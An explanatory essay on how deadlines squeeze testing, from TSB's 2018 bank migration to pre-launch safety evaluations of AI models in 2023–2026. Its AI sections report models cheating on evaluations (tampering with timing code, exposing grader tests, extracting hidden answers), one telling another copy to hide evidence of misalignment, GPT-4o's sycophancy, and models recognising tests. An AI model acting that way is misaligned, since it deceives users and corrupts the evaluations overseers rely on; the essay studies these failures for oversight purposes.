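TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds's computer systems under a contract that allowed this until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own system. In November 2015 Sabadell announced that the move would be complete by the end of 2017, a date that no law or contract required.

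The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why the regulator fined TSB, quotes a 2015 planning paper. The plan was "designed back from the y/end 2017 deadline," on what the paper called a right-to-left basis. A right-to-left plan starts with the finish date and fits the tasks into the time available, which can hide the fact that they need more time. A left-to-right plan sets the date by estimating how long each task will take.

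TSB gave itself about two years for work that no British bank had completed in under three. In September 2017, executives told the board that they would miss the November date. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) reports that TSB described the original date as a "forcing mechanism" to make people work quickly, and admitted that it had based the date on very little information.

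The board asked for a new plan. Nine days later, before anyone had finished it, TSB announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018, so the planners again had to fit the work to a date.

They also had a better estimate of the testing time than the one they used. A consulting firm had measured how fast TSB was completing its user acceptance tests, in which staff check that each function does what the bank needs. In September, the firm calculated that at that pace the full set would take 33 weeks, until May 2018, and a smaller set would take until the end of February. The new plan kept slightly more tests than the smaller set and scheduled nearly all of them to finish by the end of December, on the assumption that the pace would improve, but they finished in April.

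| Kind of test | First plan | Second plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| User acceptance tests | March 2017 | December 2017 | Finished April 2018 |
| The same kind of tests with real customer data | August 2017 | December 2017 | Finished April 2018 |
| Separate phase to repeat earlier tests on the final software | None | January 2018 | Dropped |
| Tests of speed, capacity, security and recovery | July 2017 | November 2017, with extra tests by March 2018 | Finished mid-April 2018 |

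As the tests ran late, TSB ran different kinds at the same time instead of one after another, so developers were changing software that other teams had already tested. TSB skipped the phase that would have caught faults introduced by those changes because it ran out of time, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, though it repeated some tests during other work. The bank acknowledged that it might find more defects than expected after the move.

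Two other dates added to the pressure on TSB. In January 2018 the bank learned that it had to move to its new system by June to keep its existing method of calculating how much capital it needed. On February 23 Sabadell publicly named the weekend of April 21 for the move.

The shortage of time also limited scrutiny of the project. Executives asked TSB's risk oversight team, which checked the work independently, to wind up its reviews on April 8 because they did not want new findings that nobody would have time to deal with. On April 10, none of the twelve written statements in which departments were to confirm that they were ready was complete. The board met on April 18 to consider the move, with a 972-page supporting memo and four of the statements still missing.

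TSB moved its customers over the weekend of April 20 to 22 and could not practically go back to Lloyds's system afterward. On Monday, only about 10% of internet banking login attempts succeeded. Callers who got through to the phone system waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. TSB did not return to normal until December 10. It received 225,492 complaints and paid customers £32.7 million. According to the Bank of England, the two fines were £29.75 million and £18.9 million after a 30% discount for settling.

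### The second data center

TSB's new system ran in two data centers at once. A device at the front was supposed to keep each customer's whole session at one center. Because of setup mistakes, a customer could log in at one center and have the next request go to the other, which had no usable record of the login. The customer then saw a message that the session had expired.

Even an occasional mistake of this kind does a lot of damage. If one request in five goes to the wrong center and a customer makes five requests after logging in, the chance that all five go to the right place is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so about two-thirds of sessions would fail.

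TSB had planned to test its online services under heavy load with both data centers running. At the end of February its technology supplier, a Sabadell subsidiary called SABIS, proposed using only one. Cash machines and some other services had already moved to the new system, and testing both centers would have shut the machines down for three or four hours. TSB agreed, reasoning that if one center could carry the load, two would manage easily.

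The fault existed only when both data centers were sharing the work, so a test on one could not have revealed it. Testing one center would have been enough if capacity were the only thing that could fail. TSB considered the decision to test only one center purely technical and did not tell its board about it. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that a test with both centers would probably have revealed the problem.

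TSB skipped this test to avoid an interruption, as the Pentagon had with its satellite patch, though lack of time may have contributed indirectly. TSB had intended to build a separate copy of the system, which it could have tested without affecting the cash machines. It did not have this copy before the move, partly because the equipment was in use for rehearsals of the customer data transfer, and the new plan had added more rehearsals.

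TSB and Slaughter and May, the law firm it hired to investigate, disagreed about what this meant. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds* quotes the firm's conclusion that TSB "went live with a system that was neither stable nor complete." According to Computer Weekly, the firm also criticized TSB for moving almost everyone in a single weekend without considering carefully enough whether this was right. Tech Monitor quotes the firm's criticism of testing on a live system, which limited the tests TSB could run.

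The board replied that the report did not give the full picture. TSB (2019) said that a key cause was the inconsistent setup of data centers that were supposed to be identical. It pointed to nine successful rehearsals and earlier moves, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But the pilot group was only about 0.03% the size of the bank's customer base, so it could find a broken button but not a fault that appears only when hundreds of thousands of people log in.

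The regulators treated the timetable as a failing in its own right. The evidence that it compressed testing is stronger than for HealthCare.gov, because TSB's own plans record what slipped and why. The evidence that compressed testing caused the worst of the disruption is weaker. The best-documented fault was in an area that TSB chose not to test, for a reason that would have applied even with six more months. Coding and capacity faults also contributed, and TSB might have caught some of them with more time.

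### What the extra time was for

TSB postponed its move by more than five months and still failed, while the switch to ICD-10 went well after a two-year delay. TSB used the extra months to finish building, so testing was still short and left to the end. CMS, by its own account, had largely finished changing its systems for ICD-10 before Congress moved the date. It could spend most of the final year testing with the people who would submit claims.

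The requirements also changed little. From late 2011, CMS and its partners limited yearly updates to both sets of codes so that software companies would not have to keep adjusting to new ones. HealthCare.gov's developers, by contrast, were still receiving new requirements in the summer before the launch. An extra year helps a team much less if its managers keep changing the requirements during that time.

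The new codes also arrived gradually, which helped. A claim needed them only if the treatment took place on or after October 1, and doctors often send claims days or weeks after treatment. CMS therefore saw a growing stream of new claims, whereas HealthCare.gov and TSB opened to everyone at once.

The delay does not explain all of the difference, because ICD-10 was also an easier job. Many organizations had to change their software and habits, but Medicare already had a working system for paying claims, while TSB and CMS's marketplace team were each opening a largely new system.

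Whether a delay is worth its price depends on how much it lowers the chance of failure. If postponing costs *C*, a failure would cost *L*, and the delay cuts the chance of failure from *p* to *q*, then it pays for itself when:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

A year's delay that costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 5% is worthwhile only if the failure would cost more than about $13 billion. A $10,000 check of Knight's eight servers would have been worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of a $460 million loss by only one in 46,000. Many useful checks are similarly cheap and need no postponement.

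### The cutovers nobody investigates

Three of these four cases have detailed official histories because they failed. Knight had presumably installed new code many times without trouble, and the SEC had no reason to write about those installations. As with NASA's lost spacecraft, investigating only the failures can make a common shortcut look more dangerous than it is.

Suppose that 1,000 organizations switch on new systems, and that cutting the final tests raises the chance of failure from 2% to 5%:

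| | Cut the final tests | Completed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cutovers | 600 | 400 |
| Failures | 30 | 8 |
| Successes | 570 | 392 |

Investigators who examine the 38 failures will find that tests had been cut in 30 of them, or 79%. But tests had been cut in 60% of all the cutovers, and 95% of those succeeded. Cutting tests more than doubled the risk of failure in this example, though investigators could not have learned that from the failures alone.

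A large project usually leaves out many tests, and most of the omissions turn out to be harmless. But once investigators trace a fault to the link between two data centers, the missing test of that link looks like an obvious mistake.

The state marketplaces allow a partial comparison, because those that worked and those that failed all faced the same law and opening date as HealthCare.gov. Kentucky's and Connecticut's sites worked fairly well from early on. Oregon's site never let the public complete enrollment online, and the state abandoned it in 2014. The shared deadline therefore does not explain why some sites failed and others did not. The states also differed in their contractors, their ambitions and how early they decided what they wanted.

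People inside a project tend to underestimate the risk of a rushed launch, since most of the ones they remember turned out all right. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought CMS staff had failed to recognize how bad HealthCare.gov's problems were because they were used to trouble with large projects. One official recalled a feeling before the launch that "it is always like this on major projects."

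## AI models tested before launch, 2023 to 2025

AI developers choose their own launch dates, as TSB's Spanish owner did for the bank's move. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, to release a model by a particular date between 2023 and 2025, so either could have postponed a launch. But rivals were releasing new models every few months, and a company that waited risked falling behind.

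In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers check a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before its developer releases it. They might test whether it can deceive its users, break into a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers do much of this testing themselves and also invite outsiders, such as METR, a research nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Outsiders have sometimes had access to a model for only a few days before launch.

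### Where the days go

Outside testers cannot start until the developer gives them access to the model, and the kind of access limits what they can learn. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send the model prompts and read its output. Grey-box access also gives them some of the model's internal data and lets them train the model further on their own examples. White-box access gives them full access to its internal workings.

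Testers may also need a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests that the finished model would refuse. OpenAI gives an example in its system card for GPT-5, the report on safety tests published with the model. The finished model refused every prompt when the biosecurity group SecureBio gave it tasks that involved using software tools. The helpful-only version did substantially better than experienced people. Testing only the finished model would have shown that the refusals worked, but not what someone could do by getting around them. The helpful-only version that SecureBio tested was dated July 26, 2025, 12 days before the release.

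Testers then have to adapt their tasks to the new model or write harder ones. OpenAI asked scientists to write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used and devise three problems for each, for a total of 156 questions. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more answered them to provide a human baseline. An outside group could hardly do all this in one week, so it has to prepare most of its tests beforehand.

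The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers try different instructions, provide tools and build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model work through a task in many steps. In September 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had already tested. But METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the new model's abilities, because a little work on the scaffold had raised its scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

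Finding a dangerous ability shows that a model has it, but a tester who finds nothing may have used the wrong approach. Repeating the same test won't reveal an ability that depends on a tool the testers didn't provide. The baggage tests at Terminal 5 had a similar weakness because they used uniform bags.

The number of trials matters when testing for abilities that appear only occasionally. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, could gain extra access rights on a small simulated network. It failed all 16 attempts in the first round of tests but succeeded once in 30 attempts in a later round. If the true success rate was one in 30, there was about a 58% chance that all 16 attempts would fail.

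Testers with enough computing power can run many attempts at once, but each attempt still takes just as long. One OpenAI test gives a model 24 hours to complete a data-science competition, or 100 hours in some experiments. A 100-hour attempt would take up more than half of a seven-day window.

Someone also has to read what the model did, because a score can be misleading. METR reviewed 789 runs of GPT-5. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than three 40-hour weeks. METR used another AI model to look for signs of sandbagging (performing below one's real ability during a test) and found no clear evidence. People who read some of the runs noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested and changed its approach.

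The developer may still be training the model while testers evaluate it. If the developer sends a new checkpoint, a version saved later in training, the testers have to repeat at least some of their work. Testing an early checkpoint gives them more time, but the results may not hold for the released model.

The developer also needs time to fix what testers find. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email or a web page to hijack the model. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI made some fixes before it released GPT-5 and planned others for later. These fixes changed the software around the model. A fault in the model itself may need further training, which makes earlier test results out of date.

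Fixed tasks take up a larger share of a short access window, as with the shortened test schedule in the first section. If setup takes one day and writing the report takes another, a five-day window leaves three days for testing and a 20-day window leaves 18, so four times the access allows six times the testing.

### How long outsiders had

The blogger miclchen collected published testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from an AI model, and advised readers to check the originals. OpenAI's system cards confirm 15 days for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5, and Charnock and colleagues give similar figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other entries in the table rely on passages miclchen quotes from system cards and METR's reports.

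| Model | Release | Outside testers | Published window | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | About 7 months | From the start of recruiting to release |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | 1 week | Most of the work |
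| o3 | April 16, 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Work on earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | From first access to release |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days or less | Access to an early version |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week | Access, including at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model |

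US CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, is the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The figures measure different things, so they do not show a simple trend. GPT-4's seven months include the time OpenAI spent finding testers, and each tester may have had access for less time. CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for a week but may have spent only two or three days attacking it.

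OpenAI (2025) reports that METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days, while METR put it at three weeks. METR may have counted preparation or writing that OpenAI left out. The difference matters little for judging o3, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of a few days between two models' testing times.

Excluding GPT-4, the testing windows for OpenAI's models lengthened from about a week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to three or four weeks for GPT-5. The two later Claude models had about a week each, but a different company, Anthropic, released them, and different organizations tested them. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice."

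The number of days also doesn't show how many people were working. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, an average of about 12 or 13 hours each. Microsoft's testers ran almost a million adversarial conversations with it, most of them automated. Many of the outside testers had narrow assignments, so their combined hours don't show that any one danger received months of attention.

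Developers often had very little time between the end of testing and the launch. METR stopped testing o1-preview on September 9, 2024, three days before the release. It sent OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before the release. UK AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 began on November 13, so they ended three or four days before the launch, including a weekend. In that time, a developer could adjust a filter or postpone the launch, but could hardly retrain the model and test it again.

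Even a short evaluation can find important problems. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work to get an implausibly high score. In one set of 24 experiments, it did this successfully five times. A fault that occurs in about 1% of attempts will probably appear within a few hundred, and testers can run that many in days.

The published testing periods may not be typical, because most developers' announcements give no dates for outside testing, and the testers are not entirely free to disclose them. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that its testers sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Even so, METR said publicly that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds,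 according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more elicitation would raise the scores.

### What employees and testers told the press

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its staff.

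OpenAI itself reported a much longer period of testing for GPT-4o. It gave various versions to outside red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, from early March until late June 2024, which allowed up to two and a half months of work before the launch on May 13. Both accounts can be right, because red-teaming and the tests for catastrophic risk were separate activities, and a company can rush the formal tests at the end even after months of red-teaming.

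The Financial Times made a broader claim about OpenAI's testing in April 2025, a few days before the release of o3. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for work that had once taken several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the earlier period at six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless."

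Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change if one figure covers a whole program and the other covers one tester's time with the model. METR had at least 15 days with o3, but it was only one of several testers, and others could well have had less than a week. The newspaper's sources were people doing the testing, and METR's public complaint about o3 supports their main point.

One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. If so, a one-week test would have missed them. This is the most direct claim that a short testing period can miss dangerous abilities, but it is one person's recollection, and the public accounts do not identify the abilities. Testers in 2022 were also still inventing their methods. They may have needed two months to think of the right test, and a team that already had it could perhaps have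 found the same ability much sooner. The claim is therefore better evidence about models with new abilities than about small improvements on familiar ones.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two other criticisms. OpenAI had committed to testing whether people could make its models more dangerous by fine-tuning them (training them further on specialized material). These tests require custom data and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. A former employee also called it bad practice to test a checkpoint instead of the model the company would release.

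OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about automation is reasonable for existing tests, since a computer can repeat thousands of them overnight. It is less convincing for elicitation and for abilities nobody has thought to test, because people still have to come up with new approaches.

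The reply about checkpoints is harder for outsiders to assess. Nearly identical models can differ in one important behavior, and OpenAI had an example of this within two weeks.

### The flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some asked it for advice about their mental health.

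A week later, OpenAI published a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One involved the numerical rewards that a model receives for good answers during training, which make it more likely to give similar answers. OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. It thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

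OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI decided to launch the update based on the favorable results, despite the testers' impressions.

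The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. People tend to rate flattering answers highly, so a sycophantic model can be expected to do well when users choose between versions. The ratings used in training had the same bias. Running the trial for another month would probably have produced more good ratings and made the update look even safer.

OpenAI's review does not mention a shortage of time or a launch deadline. That is only weak evidence that the company wasn't rushed, since it had little reason to volunteer that it was. But the rest of the review points to other causes. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI's researchers were already working on related problems. GPT-4o had been available for almost a year, long enough to build a test if managers had considered it important. Expert testers had noticed something wrong before the launch,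 and OpenAI could have held the update while it investigated.

A crowded release schedule might still have contributed, since OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness that year. But the most likely explanation is that the company lacked the right test and gave too little weight to the people who sensed a problem. More testing time would have helped only if someone had used it to find out why the model felt wrong.

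OpenAI watched how people used the update over the weekend and had decided by Sunday, April 27, that its behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Unlike TSB, which had no practical way back to its old system, OpenAI could return to a working model. This made the mistake much less harmful, but the rollback did not help people who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

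OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the only evidence is an expert's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Early trials take extra time, but the other two changes mainly affect what testers look for and whether anyone acts on their concerns.

### Twenty business days

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (July 2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists what a testing team needs, including enough time to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyze the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate length for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with a biological attack.

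That wording is flexible. The Code gives 20 days as an example for "most" cases and bases the proper length on the risk and on how new the testing method is. The passage does not explain why it uses 20. It covers a developer's own testers as well as outsiders, and it allows no separate time for repairs. A company could give its testers the full 20 days, receive a worrying result on the last day and still be under pressure to launch the next.

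Developers can also skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's conditions, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI law. That gives developers a strong incentive to sign.

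AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same number but qualifies it differently. According to the passage miclchen quotes, "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to carry out all the stages of an evaluation "when assessing substantially novel systems." A minor update to a familiar model would presumably need less time. The phrase "often necessary" describes how long the work tends to take and does not by itself forbid a shorter test.

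The benchmark of 20 business days is four weeks, so a one-week window provides about a quarter of that time. Among the models in the table released after the Code appeared, only GPT-5 came close to the benchmark. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, and there were 20 business days from then through August 6, the day before the release. METR had its preliminary results on the 17th of those days. It is unclear whether METR's access lasted until the release, so GPT-5 may have met the benchmark for access time but probably fell a little short for working time.

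Anthropic gave UK AISI at most five business days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about six to test Claude Opus 4.5. These windows show how far common practice was from what the Code's drafters considered appropriate. They do not show that Anthropic broke the Code, since the company also tested the models itself and the Code gives its number of days only as an example.

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. They base this judgment on the literature and discussions with experts. No experiment has compared what similar teams find when given one week or four weeks with the same model. A developer could easily get some of this evidence by letting outside testers continue for three weeks after a launch and publishing anything they find that they had missed before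 it.

Longer testing windows also have drawbacks. Developers have to assign staff to support the testers and may have to postpone a release. They may also keep changing the model during the 20 days, so the testers end up studying a version that won't be released. Stopping training at the start of the window would prevent this, but it would delay the launch by the full length of the window.

Better access can make up for some of the lost time. A tester who can see the probability of each possible answer learns more from one trial than one who sees only the model's answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, such as whether it had trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says these answers increased METR's confidence in the results. Outsiders mostly have to take such answers on trust, as the experts who reviewed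 the Mars Polar Lander did with the contractor's account of its testing. METR had more evidence than those reviewers because it ran its own tests and could read some of the model's reasoning.

METR's more basic objection to testing just before launch is that some dangers begin earlier. A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for weeks before the public can, and a thief could steal it during that time. METR noted that if it had found such serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it received access. Extending the testing period from three weeks to four would not have changed that unless the extra week came at the start.

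It recommended assessing these risks before or during training, with enough margin to cover the next improvement. METR tentatively concluded that its GPT-5 findings would probably still hold after a further advance no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. Testers can do this work well before a launch, but it depends on the developer correctly predicting how capable the next model will be.

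## AI models tested before launch, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, just over ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early checkpoint of the model over three working days, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That is the shortest testing period in miclchen's list. The European Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an example of a testing period.

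| Model | Release in 2026 | Outside testers | Published window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | US CAISI | 1 week for biology and 1 week for hacking, possibly the same week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | Apollo Research | At most 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April | SecureBio | 8 days |

SecureBio had eight days to test two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2 to 9, which included a weekend. Four entries are too few to show a trend, and developers often publish no dates. METR's summary of its work on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the kinds of access METR had but not the number of days.

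UK AISI used its three days to test only whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it internally. It found no sabotage, and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. But the institute warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage work extremely rarely or wait until it was confident it would not be caught. More time would have let the institute try more scenarios and given it a better chance of catching rare sabotage, but would have done little to expose a model that was waiting for a safe opportunity.

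Anthropic's main behavioral audit consisted of about 2,400 simulated investigations, and the company acknowledged that an audit of this size was certain to miss some very rare failures. If the investigations were independent, a failure that occurs once in 800 investigations would have had about a 95% chance of appearing, while one that occurs once in 10,000 would have had about a 21% chance.

A short testing period can still be enough to reveal what a model can do. CAISI spent a week testing the model's hacking ability, ran it on hundreds of challenges, and discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

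### An evaluator that gave no verdict

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception and other misaligned behavior, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. Apollo found no severe misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time. It gave no formal assessment and endorsed a statement that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model.

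UK AISI's experience differed from Apollo's, most likely because the two groups ran different scenarios. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two previous Claude models. UK AISI also had a prepared set of tasks that it could run on all three models, and three days were enough to run them. Apollo expected to need much longer to invent new tests.

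Apollo's problem was therefore partly a lack of time and partly an immature method. It might have had a usable test by February if it had received the model in December. It would also have had one if someone had already worked out how to test a model that recognizes tests.

Apollo's refusal was more useful than an approval without evidence, such as those Defense Department managers gave to untested Year 2000 systems. Anthropic published Apollo's statement, so anyone can see that this check was not completed. But the refusal did not stop the launch, because no law or contract made the release depend on Apollo's opinion.

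### A model that debugged its own tests

Anthropic disclosed that the schedule also led its staff to use Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software testing it, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure." A misaligned model could, in principle, have tampered with the tests meant to expose it.

The company did not consider this a significant risk for Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own, and that it had found no evidence of such goals. The second argument is partly circular, since the company may have relied in part on tests that the model had helped to repair. UK AISI's results are more independent but covered only one kind of sabotage.

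Anthropic expected the problem to grow, and warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" if development stays this fast. Newman and colleagues found signs of the same problem among software developers in their survey of code review.

Using an older model for the debugging would remove much of the risk, though it might be slower. Anthropic did something similar in its behavioral audit, using a version of Claude Opus 4.5 to run and score the investigations.

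The mistakes found soon after the launch were small. By March 6, Anthropic had found 17 more cases in which the model had cheated or used an unintended solution on tests of research and general knowledge. Correcting them lowered three scores by less than a quarter of a percentage point each. A fault in a test for sabotage could stay hidden much longer than one in these tests of ability, which rival companies and customers also watch closely.

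### Tests that the model had outgrown

Anthropic tested the model on 37 of the 40 hacking challenges in a public set called Cybench, leaving out three partly because of time. The omission hardly mattered, because the set was already too easy to measure the model's limits. The model solved 93% of the 37 challenges on a single attempt and all of them within 30 attempts.

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the test scores the company had used to rule this out. Anthropic then relied mainly on the judgment of its staff, including a survey of 16 people. None of them thought the model had reached that level, though some thought it might with better supporting software. Another month with the old tests would not have settled the question, because Anthropic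 needed longer and harder tasks, which it said it might build.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, argued that capabilities were advancing much too fast for Anthropic to maintain its formal testing procedures. The shortage of time he describes is in the months between models rather than the days before one launch.

In one trial, the time allowed may have affected the result itself. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The trials of three models gave people different amounts of time:

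| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |

People did better with more days rather than with the newest model. With only three trials, this order could easily be a coincidence, but Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the gap. If so, a shorter trial can make a model look safer than it is, because its users have less time to benefit from it. An extra day would probably not have changed the decision, since the average of 6.6 failures was far above 1.8, the level below which the company would have been concerned.

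### Days, queries and money

In July 2026 several testers complained to the press. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often had to share one connection to the model with capped usage, so they reached the cap before finishing a thorough test.

A usage cap can limit testing as much as a deadline can. Suppose a developer allows 1,000 trials a day, shared equally among five groups. In five days, each group can run 1,000 trials, which gives it about a 63% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 trials. If each group had its own allowance of 1,000 trials a day, it could run 5,000 in the same period and would have a chance of more than 99%. Running 5,000 trials each under the shared cap would take 25 days. Raising the cap uses more of the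 developer's computing power but does not delay the launch, so it is one of the easier improvements to make.

Other obstacles were financial. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, one that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal thought building it responsibly would mean buying information about such vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, regardless of how long the testing window was.

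Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed both the short windows and the limited access to the fact that companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side." That dependence makes the testers' complaints harder to judge, because it gives them a reason to understate their problems in public. People who sell testing, however, also have a reason to ask for more of it. The published windows for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 do show that some tests lasted only days.

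### An estimate between 11 and 270 hours

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a test can fail for reasons other than haste. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In some tasks, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts:

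| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reliable at this length |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester excludes the attempts with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Running 1,000 attempts instead of ten would make each percentage more precise, but testers still would not know which one reflects the model's real ability. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes in its tasks or discourage the model from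 using them, then rerun the tests. That work also takes time, but testers can do much of it between launches.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on evidence from the model's developer. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR said it had not changed any because of OpenAI's review.

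METR found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably catch something worse. The argument is weaker for a model that hides its intentions well, as METR recognized. If the next model misbehaves less, OpenAI may have removed the tendency, or it may only have taught the model to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional test before launch cannot tell the two apart, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

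### Tests that the model recognizes

Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use. UK AISI showed three Claude models records of conversations and asked them which were evaluations:

| Model | Correct choice between a test and a real conversation | Single test recognized as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 45.5% |

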